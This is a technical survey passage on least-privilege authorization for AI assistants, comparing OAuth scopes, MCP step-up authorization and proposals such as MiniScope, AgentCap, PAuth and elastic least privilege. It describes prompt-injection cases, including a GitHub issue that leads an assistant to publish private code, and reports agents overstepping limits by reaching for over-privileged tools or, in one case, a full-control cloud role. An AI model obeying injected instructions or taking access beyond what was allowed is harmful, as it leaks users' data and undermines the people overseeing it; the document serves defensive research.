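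Xu compared competing grants on their numbers of operations, changes and services, and on whether they permit any administrative operations. Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 43 of 150 Google pairs (28.7%). On Graph, the rate was 23.4% for work accounts and 15.7% for applications acting on their own.

The other 107 Google pairs are easier to decide than the formal definition suggests. In each pair, one grant was at least as small as the other on all four measures and smaller on at least one, so a reviewer who accepts these measures can choose that grant.

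A single privilege level is less useful. Microsoft rates nearly every Graph permission from 1 to 4. An application that has to list and create OAuth permission grants can use either of these:

| Permission | Endpoints reached | Microsoft's level |
|---|---|---|
| `Directory.ReadWrite.All` | 355 | 4 |
| `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` | 11 | 4 |

Both grants may deserve the highest level, since a program that can create permission grants can give applications access to other data, but a shared level doesn't help anyone choose between them. Microsoft gives both grants the same level in 67.4% of competing pairs for work accounts and 74.4% for applications acting on their own. It also does so in about 61% of pairs in which one grant is smaller, so the scale is coarse in general.

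A reviewer can also weight operations by the harm they could do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing permissions. These weights are a policy choice rather than a measurement of risk. With them, `docs:editor` would score 4 and `docs:publisher` 10, because sharing changes who can open a document.

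The same proposal weights a permission according to what the assistant already has. The dangerous combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. One of the three multiplies the weight by 1.5, two multiply it by 3, and the system refuses any permission that would add the third. Permission to send email would therefore have a higher weight for an assistant that already reads private files, and an assistant that also reads outside web pages couldn't get it at all. The proposal is untested, but it covers a risk that comparing two grants in isolation would miss.

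### How MiniScope calculates a permission set

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between an assistant and the services it uses, and calculates which scopes a task needs. It works in five steps:

1. From each service's public documentation, it builds a table of the scopes that permit each method.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If everything one scope permits is also permitted by another, the first goes below the second.
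3. The assistant submits a plan that lists its intended calls.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any that are new.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes before adding the user's real credentials, which the assistant never sees.

The hierarchy in step 2 is based on the methods each scope permits because scope names can mislead. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope for reading public events permits more methods than the one for reading events in general.

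Step 4 is an integer linear program. Each scope `v` has a variable `x(v)`, which is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't:

```
minimise    the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v
subject to  for each call, the sum of x(v) over the scopes
            that permit it is at least 1
            x(v) = 1 for scopes the user has already granted
```

Zhu and colleagues base the cost of a scope on the number of methods it permits, though a developer can substitute another measure. If the cost is simply that number, the solver can return a grant that isn't minimal, because it counts a method twice when two scopes permit it. Suppose the assistant has to edit a document and then share it:

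| Grant | Cost | Tools it actually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| `docs:editor` and `docs:publisher` | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 |
| `docs:manager` | 5 | 5 |

The solver would choose `docs:manager`, which adds deletion for no reason. Charging for each method only once would fix this.

Ranking grants by number of methods wouldn't settle the BigQuery case, because it would favour `bigquery` and the user would never learn that a read-only alternative existed. Xu recommends showing such alternatives in MiniScope's existing approval prompt.

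The solver also minimises scopes for the assistant's plan, which may differ from what the user asked for. In one example in *MiniScope*, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The model adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly calculates that this requires full access to Gmail. The user has to notice that the permission request is too broad.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plans and scope tables. They generated the tasks with a language model, using the real APIs of ten applications such as Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Commercial models matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The comparison slightly understates the models' performance, because it counts any sufficient answer with a higher cost than the solver's as excessive, even if it is minimal under Xu's definition.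 But some answers didn't permit every call in the plan. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which models left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones. A calculation from the vendor's table is therefore a better starting point than a model's suggestion.

The team also compared the permissions requested by ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors with what their listed actions needed. It found six connectors with excessive permissions in late 2025:

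| Connector | Methods permitted | Methods permitted by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only read features, but their permissions also allowed them to change and delete data. In Claude's Google Drive connector, the excess permissions came from an optional scope. Both companies may have since changed the permissions they request.

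### Whether adding scopes step by step leads to a larger grant

MiniScope plans the whole task first, while MCP's step-up authorization handles one call at a time. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can add up to more permission than the task needs. With the job-based scopes above, an assistant might choose `docs:editor` to read a document and then need `docs:publisher` to share it. It would then have permission to edit, though `docs:publisher` alone would have covered both calls.

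Xu tested how often this happens with 23,448 synthetic workflows of two to eight methods, each within a single Google API. A program that chose the narrowest minimal grant at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Even a program that chose the widest minimal grant at each step ended with a larger grant than necessary in only 5.5% of cases.

This supports MCP's advice to add scopes as tasks need them, at least for services with scopes like Google's. Xu couldn't repeat the test on Graph because its table lacks the necessary structure. The test also measures only the total at the end of one workflow, not how a grant grows from task to task under MCP's union rule.

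### Which grant models choose

Xu gave six frontier models, each from a different company, 285 Graph tasks with a list of sufficient grants for each. Some of the grants were minimal and others were larger, and the list didn't show which were which. The instruction was to choose the one that gave the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, the models chose:

| Choice | Share of decisions |
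|---|---|
| A minimal grant | 99.0% |
| The grant with the fewest operations | 74.1% |
| A grant that was smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| A grant that another option matched or beat on every measure | 22.1% |

In 18.1% of decisions, these models chose a grant that allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest one on the list. They would still get a nearly perfect score on a test that checks only whether the grant is minimal.

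In a separate test with only minimal grants on the list, the models chose the narrowest one 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permission names. This rose to 79.9% when they also saw how many operations each grant permitted. The counts helped some models more than others. With them, three models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so only 53.1–76.5% of the time.

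Choosing from a list is easier than writing a scope request, where a model can also ask for too little or invent a scope. The results therefore show how models rank sufficient grants, but not how often deployed assistants request too much.

### Whether agents use more powerful tools than they need

When a grant permits several tools, the model still chooses among them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests this choice. Each of its 544 scenarios has one task and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three of the tools have limited privileges, and the other three have broader access, make longer-lasting changes or bypass safeguards. The model has five turns, and the limited tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions.

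The main score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses a powerful tool before trying all three limited ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures made assistants more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a powerful tool after trying one limited tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. On a server with separate scopes, such a switch might trigger a scope challenge, and the user would then see a request for administrative access when the assistant only needed to try again.

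A rerun in October 2026 shows that the main score can hide later misuse. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry failed tools. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B:

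| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all limited ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| The instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved the main score but mostly delayed the model's switch to a powerful tool. The model tried each limited tool once and then used a powerful one, even though a second attempt with any limited tool would have worked. A low score can also mean that the model gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early, but without extra guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

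A server developer can add similar notes to tool descriptions with little effort. But even with both the notes and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Only a grant that excludes such tools reliably prevents their use.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with skills, which are written guides to particular kinds of task. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. It ranks skills and tools on five levels, from observing to bulk or administrative control, but doesn't show the models these levels. In the first part, the model chooses one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, it receives a skill and, for each of 1,543 requests, has to choose suitable tools from the 56 to 62 available.

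Overall, the models failed 35.5–52.7% of the time in the first part and 45.2–66.6% in the second. The wording of the request made a large difference:

| Choice | Type of request | Failure rate across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The necessary authority is fairly clear | 3.3–16.7% |
| Skill | The wording suggests a broader scope than necessary | 75.3–87.3% |
| Tools | The right tools are straightforward | 4.5–50.9% |
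| Tools | A broader tool needs fewer inputs | 75.0–97.8% |
| Tools | The request is close to the skill's limit | 71.1–96.0% |

The figures for tools probably overstate the danger. The second part counts any tool outside the reference set as excessive, even if it is no more powerful than those in the set. It also counts an empty or unreadable answer as a failure, which accounts for 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6%. The first part is clearer because it counts a skill as excessive only if its level is higher than that of the correct skill.

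Both benchmarks are designed to avoid incomparable grants. Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tools had more privilege, and *FORTIS* has one correct level for each request. In real permission tables, a request may not have a single smallest sufficient grant.

Models seem fairly good at avoiding clearly excessive grants when asked to, and much worse when they are simply trying to finish a task. This could explain the high failure rates despite the 99.0% in Xu's experiment. Xu told the models to choose the least authority and gave them a short list of sufficient grants. *FORTIS* gave no such instruction when models chose a skill, and neither did the basic version of ToolPrivBench.

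### A procedure for reviewing a grant

A developer or administrator can choose a grant as follows:

1. **List the operations.** Write down what the task needs, based on the user's request and not only on the assistant's plan.
2. **List the alternatives.** For each operation, find every scope that permits it in the service's documentation. Combine these into sufficient grants and remove any whose reach contains that of a smaller one.
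3. **Compare what remains.** If there is more than one grant, count the operations, changes and services, and note any administrative operations. Remove any grant that another matches or beats on every measure.
4. **Consider the context.** Check what else the assistant can already do and how long it will keep the grant. *CreepScope* (2026) treats authority that an agent keeps after its last use as a separate problem from whether each call had permission.
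5. **Test the choice.** Run the task, then remove one scope at a time and run it again. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, use this method to find unnecessary permissions in the rule files of coding assistants.
6. **Record the decision.** Include the alternatives and the reason for rejecting them.

The list of alternatives in step 2 is still necessary because the test in step 5 can't detect when a smaller scope would be enough. If an assistant that only reads documents has `docs:manager` as its one scope, removing it makes the task fail, even though the smaller `docs:editor` would also work. The test should also include rare but legitimate operations, since a grant that is too small will interrupt users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

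For the BigQuery task, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Read project metadata |
| Minimal grants | `bigquery`; `cloud-platform.read-only` |
| Operations | 286; 565 |
| Changes | 144; 61 |
| Services | 10; 27 |
| Choice | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
| Reason | The assistant reads outside documents, and altered data would be worse than a leak |
| Accepted risk | It can reach 27 services instead of 10 |
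| Next review | When Google changes its scopes or the assistant gets a way to send data out |

If the assistant later gets permission to send email, a prompt injection could make it email data from any of the 27 services to an attacker. `bigquery` might then be the safer grant, even though it permits more changes.

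## What a scope cannot express, and what could be added

Suppose a user can open 4,000 documents on the document server. The user asks an assistant to summarise the 12 contracts with one supplier, then share the newest one with a colleague. The narrowest grant for this is `docs:read docs:share`, and it permits far more than the user asked for:

| Question | What the user asked for | What the grant permits |
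|---|---|---|
| Which items? | 12 contracts | All 4,000 documents |
| Which argument values? | One contract, shared with one colleague | Any document, shared with anyone |
| For what purpose? | A summary | Anything |
| How many times? | One share | Any number |
| For how long? | Until the task ends | Until the token expires, or longer with a refresh token |
| Where may the contents go? | To the user and the colleague | To any service where the assistant can send data |

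The cause in every row is that a scope covers a kind of action, while the user asked for particular actions with particular arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes can't close this gap, because arguments combine in too many ways, amounts of money vary continuously, and some values don't exist until the task is under way. For example, a server can't define a scope in advance that expresses "a quarter of my card balance".

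Finer scopes still help when the useful distinctions are few and known beforehand. For example, the document server's developer could split `docs:share` into one scope for sharing inside the company and another for sharing outside it, but neither would limit the assistant to one contract.

### Harm when every call is within scope

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described how an attacker could use a public GitHub issue to obtain private code. The attacker posts an issue containing a prompt injection. When the user asks an assistant to look through the issues, the model follows the injected instruction, reads the user's private repositories and publishes what it finds.

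Researchers demonstrated this attack without using a bug in GitHub's MCP server. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server worked through the user's account and could therefore reach the private data. The harm came from combining the assistant's permissions to read the issue, read the private code and write to a public repository.

Parkinson and colleagues show how much authority a user might grant in such a case. A classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope lets an assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's issues requires only two read-only tools in that repository. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the leak. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that might involve another repository.

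Actions within scope can cause harm other than leaks. In a pilot for *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, a payment the user had legitimately requested went through twice. Both payments used a permitted action on a permitted resource, so the scope gave no grounds for refusing the second.

### Scopes generated from a call's arguments

A server can make its scopes narrower than its tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026, the scopes that a call requires may depend on its arguments. If the assistant tries to read one contract, the document server could reply:

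```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="docs:read:contract-0412",
    resource_metadata="<address of the metadata document>"
```

The new token would let the assistant read that contract and no other. Suppose the assistant can already list titles and the 12 contracts are in a folder of 150 documents. The developer then has several options:

| Scope | Prompts needed to read the contracts | Documents the assistant can read |
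|---|---|---|
| `docs:read` | 1 | 4,000 |
| One scope for the folder | 1 | 150 |
| One scope per document, with a separate call for each | 12 | 12 |
| One scope per document, with one call for all 12 | 1 | 12 |

The last option requires a new tool that reads several documents at once, so that the server can put all 12 scopes into one challenge. The folder scope is less precise but much easier to build.

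If each document has its own scope, the authorization server also has to issue scopes that nobody registered in advance and look up document titles, because users won't recognise `contract-0412` on a consent page. The token gets longer with each document, and under MCP's union rule the client keeps requesting the scopes for earlier documents.

The assistant still chooses the arguments, so a prompt injection could make it request the payroll file. The user would at least see a prompt that names the file. With `docs:read`, the server would return it without prompting the user.

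### Structured authorization details

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define an OAuth parameter for requests that don't fit into a scope name. The parameter, `authorization_details`, contains a list of structured entries. Their own examples include a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant and different rights for different file paths. For the supplier contracts, a request might contain:

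```
[
  {
    "type": "document_access",
    "locations": ["<address of the document server>"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "documents": ["contract-0412", <11 more>]
  },
  {
    "type": "document_access",
    "locations": ["<address of the document server>"],
    "actions": ["share"],
    "documents": ["contract-0412"],
    "recipients": ["<the colleague>"]
  }
]
```

Every entry needs a `type`, which determines the other fields the entry may contain. The RFC defines some common fields, such as `locations` and `actions`. The server's developer would have to define `documents` and `recipients`, and could add a field for the number of uses.

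The request has two entries because an entry covers every combination of the values in its common fields. For example, an entry that lists reading and writing as actions and contacts and photos as data covers all four combinations. If the document server followed the same rule, a single entry with both actions and all 12 contracts would let the assistant share every contract.

The authorization server must reject any entry with an unknown type or field. A client that misspells `recipients` therefore gets an error instead of permission to share with anyone.

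The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't list RFC 9396 among its standards, and it uses only selected features of those it does list, to stay secure, interoperable and simple. A scope challenge has no field for RFC 9396's authorization details, so a general-purpose client can't find out which entries to request. A company that builds both the client and the server could define a private format, but other assistants wouldn't support it.

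Authorization details would also be harder to combine than scopes. An MCP client can merge two lists of scope names without knowing what they mean. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to compare two sets of authorization details, because the meaning of each field depends on the API. The authorization server needs separate code for each type to check whether a new request exceeds what the user has already approved.

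Sharma and colleagues object that authorization details still require a separate approval for each call, and that every value must be known in advance. They overstate the first problem, since one request can contain several entries and the user can approve them together. They are right that needing every value in advance is a limit. Authorization details can cover 12 contracts that the user has already selected, but they can't express a payment that depends on a balance the assistant hasn't looked up yet.

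### Policy checks on each call

The document server can also apply rules that don't appear in the token. For example, it might allow each client to read at most 20 documents an hour. After the assistant has read the 12 contracts, a prompt injection could make it read only eight more within the hour, not the remaining 3,988. This requires no change to the client and no extra prompt for the user. But the developer has to guess a suitable limit, and someone who needs 50 documents in an hour will be blocked after 20.

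*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argues for making the authorization decision at each tool call. The main unsolved problems it identifies are enforcement during a task and limits on what an agent accumulates over several calls.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, place a more detailed check between the assistant and its tools. An administrator writes a policy for each tool. Adapted from their banking example, a policy for sharing might look like this:

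```
grant share_document {
  action: write
  resource: "documents/contracts"
  intent: [send_contract]
  requires: [read_document]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The assistant must have permission to read before it can get permission to share. The permission to share lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The `bound_params` line makes AgentCap check where the recipient's address came from. If the address appears in the user's request, AgentCap allows the call. If it appears only in the text of a contract, AgentCap blocks the call, so a supplier can't add its own address through a prompt injection.

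The `intent` line is weaker because the assistant's model supplies the purpose that AgentCap checks against the list. A model that has followed an injected instruction can still supply a permitted purpose.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of simulated attacks, with 949 cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent:

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
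|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are strong results, but they depend on good policies. The researchers wrote theirs by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of the tools and tasks, whereas the administrator of a general-purpose assistant doesn't have a list of what users will ask for. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or a source of untrusted text unlabelled.

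Having a model write the policies would save that work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, which has a model write a policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.04% of the AgentDojo tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often refused legitimate calls because the model had failed to predict their arguments.

### Approval of individual actions

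A prompt before each action can show every detail that a scope leaves out, such as the contract's title and the colleague's address. It doesn't require anyone to write a policy in advance. But it works only if the user reads it, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding assistant. Most of those prompts are probably harmless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

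Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. It judges each action with a classifier, which can also be wrong. In a separate test, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in auto mode comparing well.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many probably rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach rather than because they had noticed a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to one decision about a task than to each of its steps.

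On the document server, it would make sense to let the assistant read the 12 contracts without asking the user, but to require the user's approval before it shares one.

### How PAuth derives permission from the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), a system in which the user approves the task itself. Each server determines which calls the task requires and accepts those without prompting the user again.

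Their main example involves a card company and a bank. The user writes: if my card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my bank account. PAuth then works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and a proxy sends it to both servers with a description of all the available tools.
2. The bank's own language model translates the task into a short program. This model has no access to emails, web pages or other outside data, so a prompt injection in that material can't reach it.
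3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine the payment. The result is called a slice.
4. The assistant asks the card company for the balance. The card company returns $1,200 in a signed envelope.
5. The assistant asks the bank to pay $300 and attaches the envelope.
6. The bank checks the envelope and compares the payment with its slice. If everything matches, it makes the payment.

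The bank's slice looks roughly like this:

```
let balance = card.getBalance(user)
assert balance > 1000
bank.transfer(user's account, card account, balance / 4)
```

The envelope has three parts:

| Part | In the example | What it lets the bank check |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1200 | A quarter is $300 |
| Origin | `card.getBalance(user)` | The number is the card balance, not some other figure |
| Signature | The card company's | The assistant didn't invent or change the number |

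If the assistant tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, the call doesn't match the slice, so the bank asks the user about that payment. If the bank's model can't produce a valid program after two retries, the bank treats no call as approved in advance.

#### How Sharma and colleagues tested it

The researchers built a benchmark of 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, mostly adapted from AgentDojo. Of these tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition:

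| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without an extra prompt | Calls outside the task that PAuth stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to be specific | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

In this table, "stopped" means that the server asked the user to approve the call rather than refusing it outright. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* also notes this difference. Anthropic's results suggest that some users would approve the call anyway, though PAuth's prompts should be rarer and more specific than those in the coding study.

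The 29 tasks that needed rewriting were vague or referred to information elsewhere. One told the assistant to invite a new colleague to "the necessary channels" and to look for details in a message. The rewritten version gave the colleague's name and address and listed two channels. In practice, the assistant would often have to find these details and rewrite the task for the user to sign. If the message contained a prompt injection, the rewritten task could include the attacker's address. PAuth highlights such additions, but the user still has to notice that the address is wrong.

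Tasks that involve writing are also difficult. A server can calculate a quarter of $1,200, but it can't predict the exact words of a summary. PAuth represents text from a model as a value that matches nothing. If the user asked the assistant to email a summary of the contracts, the mail server would have to ask for approval unless the finished text was already part of the signed task. PAuth therefore suits payments and bookings better than many of the document tasks people give assistants.

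It is less clear how PAuth handles repeated calls. Sharma and colleagues describe a check that compares each call with the rules, but they don't describe a step that marks a rule as used. They tested calls that changed arguments, switched tools or skipped conditions, and they don't mention repeating a correct payment. They leave it to the server to prevent an assistant from reusing a call from another session.

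Each server also has to run a language model and receive the full text of the task, including parts that concern other companies. The model costs $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on which one the server uses. That is cheap for a bank transfer, but sharing the text may be a bigger obstacle if the task mentions something private.

### Elastic least privilege

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, doesn't try to work out what the user's task requires. It limits how much extra authority an assistant can hold and for how long. The proposal has five main parts:

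- The **baseline** is what the assistant always has, such as permission to list titles.
- The **envelope** is the most it may request without a change of policy.
- A **lease** ends each extra permission automatically. With the example settings, reading lasts at most 60 minutes and writing 20.
- The **budget** shrinks while the assistant holds extra permissions and refills over time. When it runs out, all the extra permissions end.
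- The **ceiling** forbids combining untrusted input, private data and a way to send information out or change something, however much budget is left.

The assistant's model can see what each permission costs and return it early. The limits apply even if it ignores the costs.

Expired permissions count toward the ceiling for the rest of the session, because the model may still have the information it read with them.

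Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack like the one on GitHub, in which an injected instruction makes the assistant request one private repository a minute and then try to publish the code. The ceiling blocks publication. The assistant gets access to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out, and the owner sees a single request for the other 22. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the idea, so the simulation isn't evidence of how well the approach would work in practice.

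The simulation shows that the ceiling matters more than the time limits, because an assistant can leak a document in seconds, long before a lease expires. But the ceiling might also block the user's request on the document server, because the supplier's contracts are private, an outsider wrote part of them, and sharing one changes who can read it. The owner would then have to approve an exception.

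The approach also requires every permission to pass through one service and someone to label each tool correctly. If the assistant can use a credential that this service didn't issue, the limits don't apply to that credential.

### Resources that an agent acquires during its work

Some calls give the assistant new ways to act. Suppose the document server adds a tool that creates access keys for other programs. A scope for that tool would let the assistant create a key, but wouldn't determine what the key could do afterwards.

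In a similar case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode detected the mismatch and stopped the action.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a separate decision before an assistant can use anything it acquires. In one of their examples, a task allows the assistant to spend $20 on a single isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The procedure has six stages:

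1. **Propose:** the system checks whether the task permits such a purchase.
2. **Reserve:** it sets aside the $20.
3. **Dispatch:** it sends the order to the cloud provider.
4. **Quarantine:** it holds whatever the provider returns, so the assistant can't use it yet.
5. **Resolve:** it asks the provider what the new resource can actually do.
6. **Activate:** it compares the answer with the task's limits and either releases the resource or keeps it locked.

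If the computer arrives with an administrator's credential, the system refuses to activate it, even though the payment and delivery are in order. The same check can stop an assistant from signing up for four free services under different names when the task allows only one. Even after activation, the assistant never receives the credential, but sends requests through a broker that checks each use again.

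In tests of the rules, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to MCP and Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorization. They designed these cases themselves, so the results show that the system follows its rules but not that the rules cover every kind of resource. The system also needs reliable information from each provider, and a resource stays locked if the provider's answer is incomplete.

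### Why plain scopes are worth keeping

Plain scopes already work with ordinary OAuth software. PAuth requires a language model at every participating server, and authorization details require clients and authorization servers that support the same types. Many MCP clients have not yet adopted even the July 2026 revision, so a server that depended on PAuth or authorization details would lose most of its users.

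Users can also understand a well-written scope. "Read every document that you can open" is broad but clear. A page listing 12 document titles might be clearer, but one listing 12 documents, two actions, a recipient, a time limit and a count would take some study.

Scope checks are simple to run and test. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, typical requests took about 2 milliseconds with scopes in the token and 14 to 24 milliseconds with a separate policy program. Neither delay would bother a user, but developers can make more mistakes with a policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed a customer-service policy and found that two of its rules conflicted, which made it impossible to delete a customer.

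A plain scope also limits what an assistant can do when everyone has misunderstood the task. If a token lacks `docs:delete`, a correctly built server won't delete anything, whatever the user meant or the model inferred. Sharma and colleagues call scopes the wrong abstraction for assistants. That is fair if a scope has to describe the whole task, but a scope can still set an outer limit within which a more precise check works.

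### Who has to interpret the request

Suppose the user asks for a summary of "our important supplier contracts" and doesn't say which ones those are. Somebody or something has to turn this into a list of 12 documents. The remedies differ in who does that and what happens after a mistake:

| Remedy | Who interprets the request | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scopes | Nobody has to choose the documents in advance | The assistant can read all 4,000 either way |
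| Scopes from arguments | The assistant, when it makes a call | The user sees a request for the wrong contract |
| Authorization details | The client, before the work starts | The grant covers the wrong contracts |
| Fixed limits on each call | Nobody | The assistant reads the wrong contracts, up to the limit |
| AgentCap | The policy's author, for tasks known in advance | AgentCap refuses a legitimate call or allows a harmful one |
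| Approval of each action | The user | The user approves the wrong action |
| PAuth | The assistant and user settle the wording, then each server's model translates it | The server asks the user, or accepts a call that the wording permits but the user didn't intend |
| Elastic least privilege | Nobody, beyond setting the general limits | The assistant reads the wrong contracts until its lease or budget ends |
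| Checks on acquired resources | Whoever sets the task's limits | The system locks a useful resource or releases one that is too powerful |

The more precise a remedy is, the more it depends on the interpretation of the user's request. If PAuth receives a list of 12 contracts, it can hold the assistant to exactly those, but it can't determine whether they are the important ones. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the user has given a clear task and checked it carefully. They found the original wording clear enough in 71 out of 100 cases, on a benchmark whose tasks are tidier than many real requests.

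For the document server, the developer can begin with measures that don't require any interpretation. A separate scope for sharing outside the company would keep most assistants from sharing documents externally. An hourly limit would reduce the number of documents an injection could expose, and a prompt before each share would show the user the contract and the recipient. If the user has already selected the 12 contracts, the server can also issue scopes for just those documents. Otherwise, the assistant needs enough access to search for them, which means reading some irrelevant contracts.
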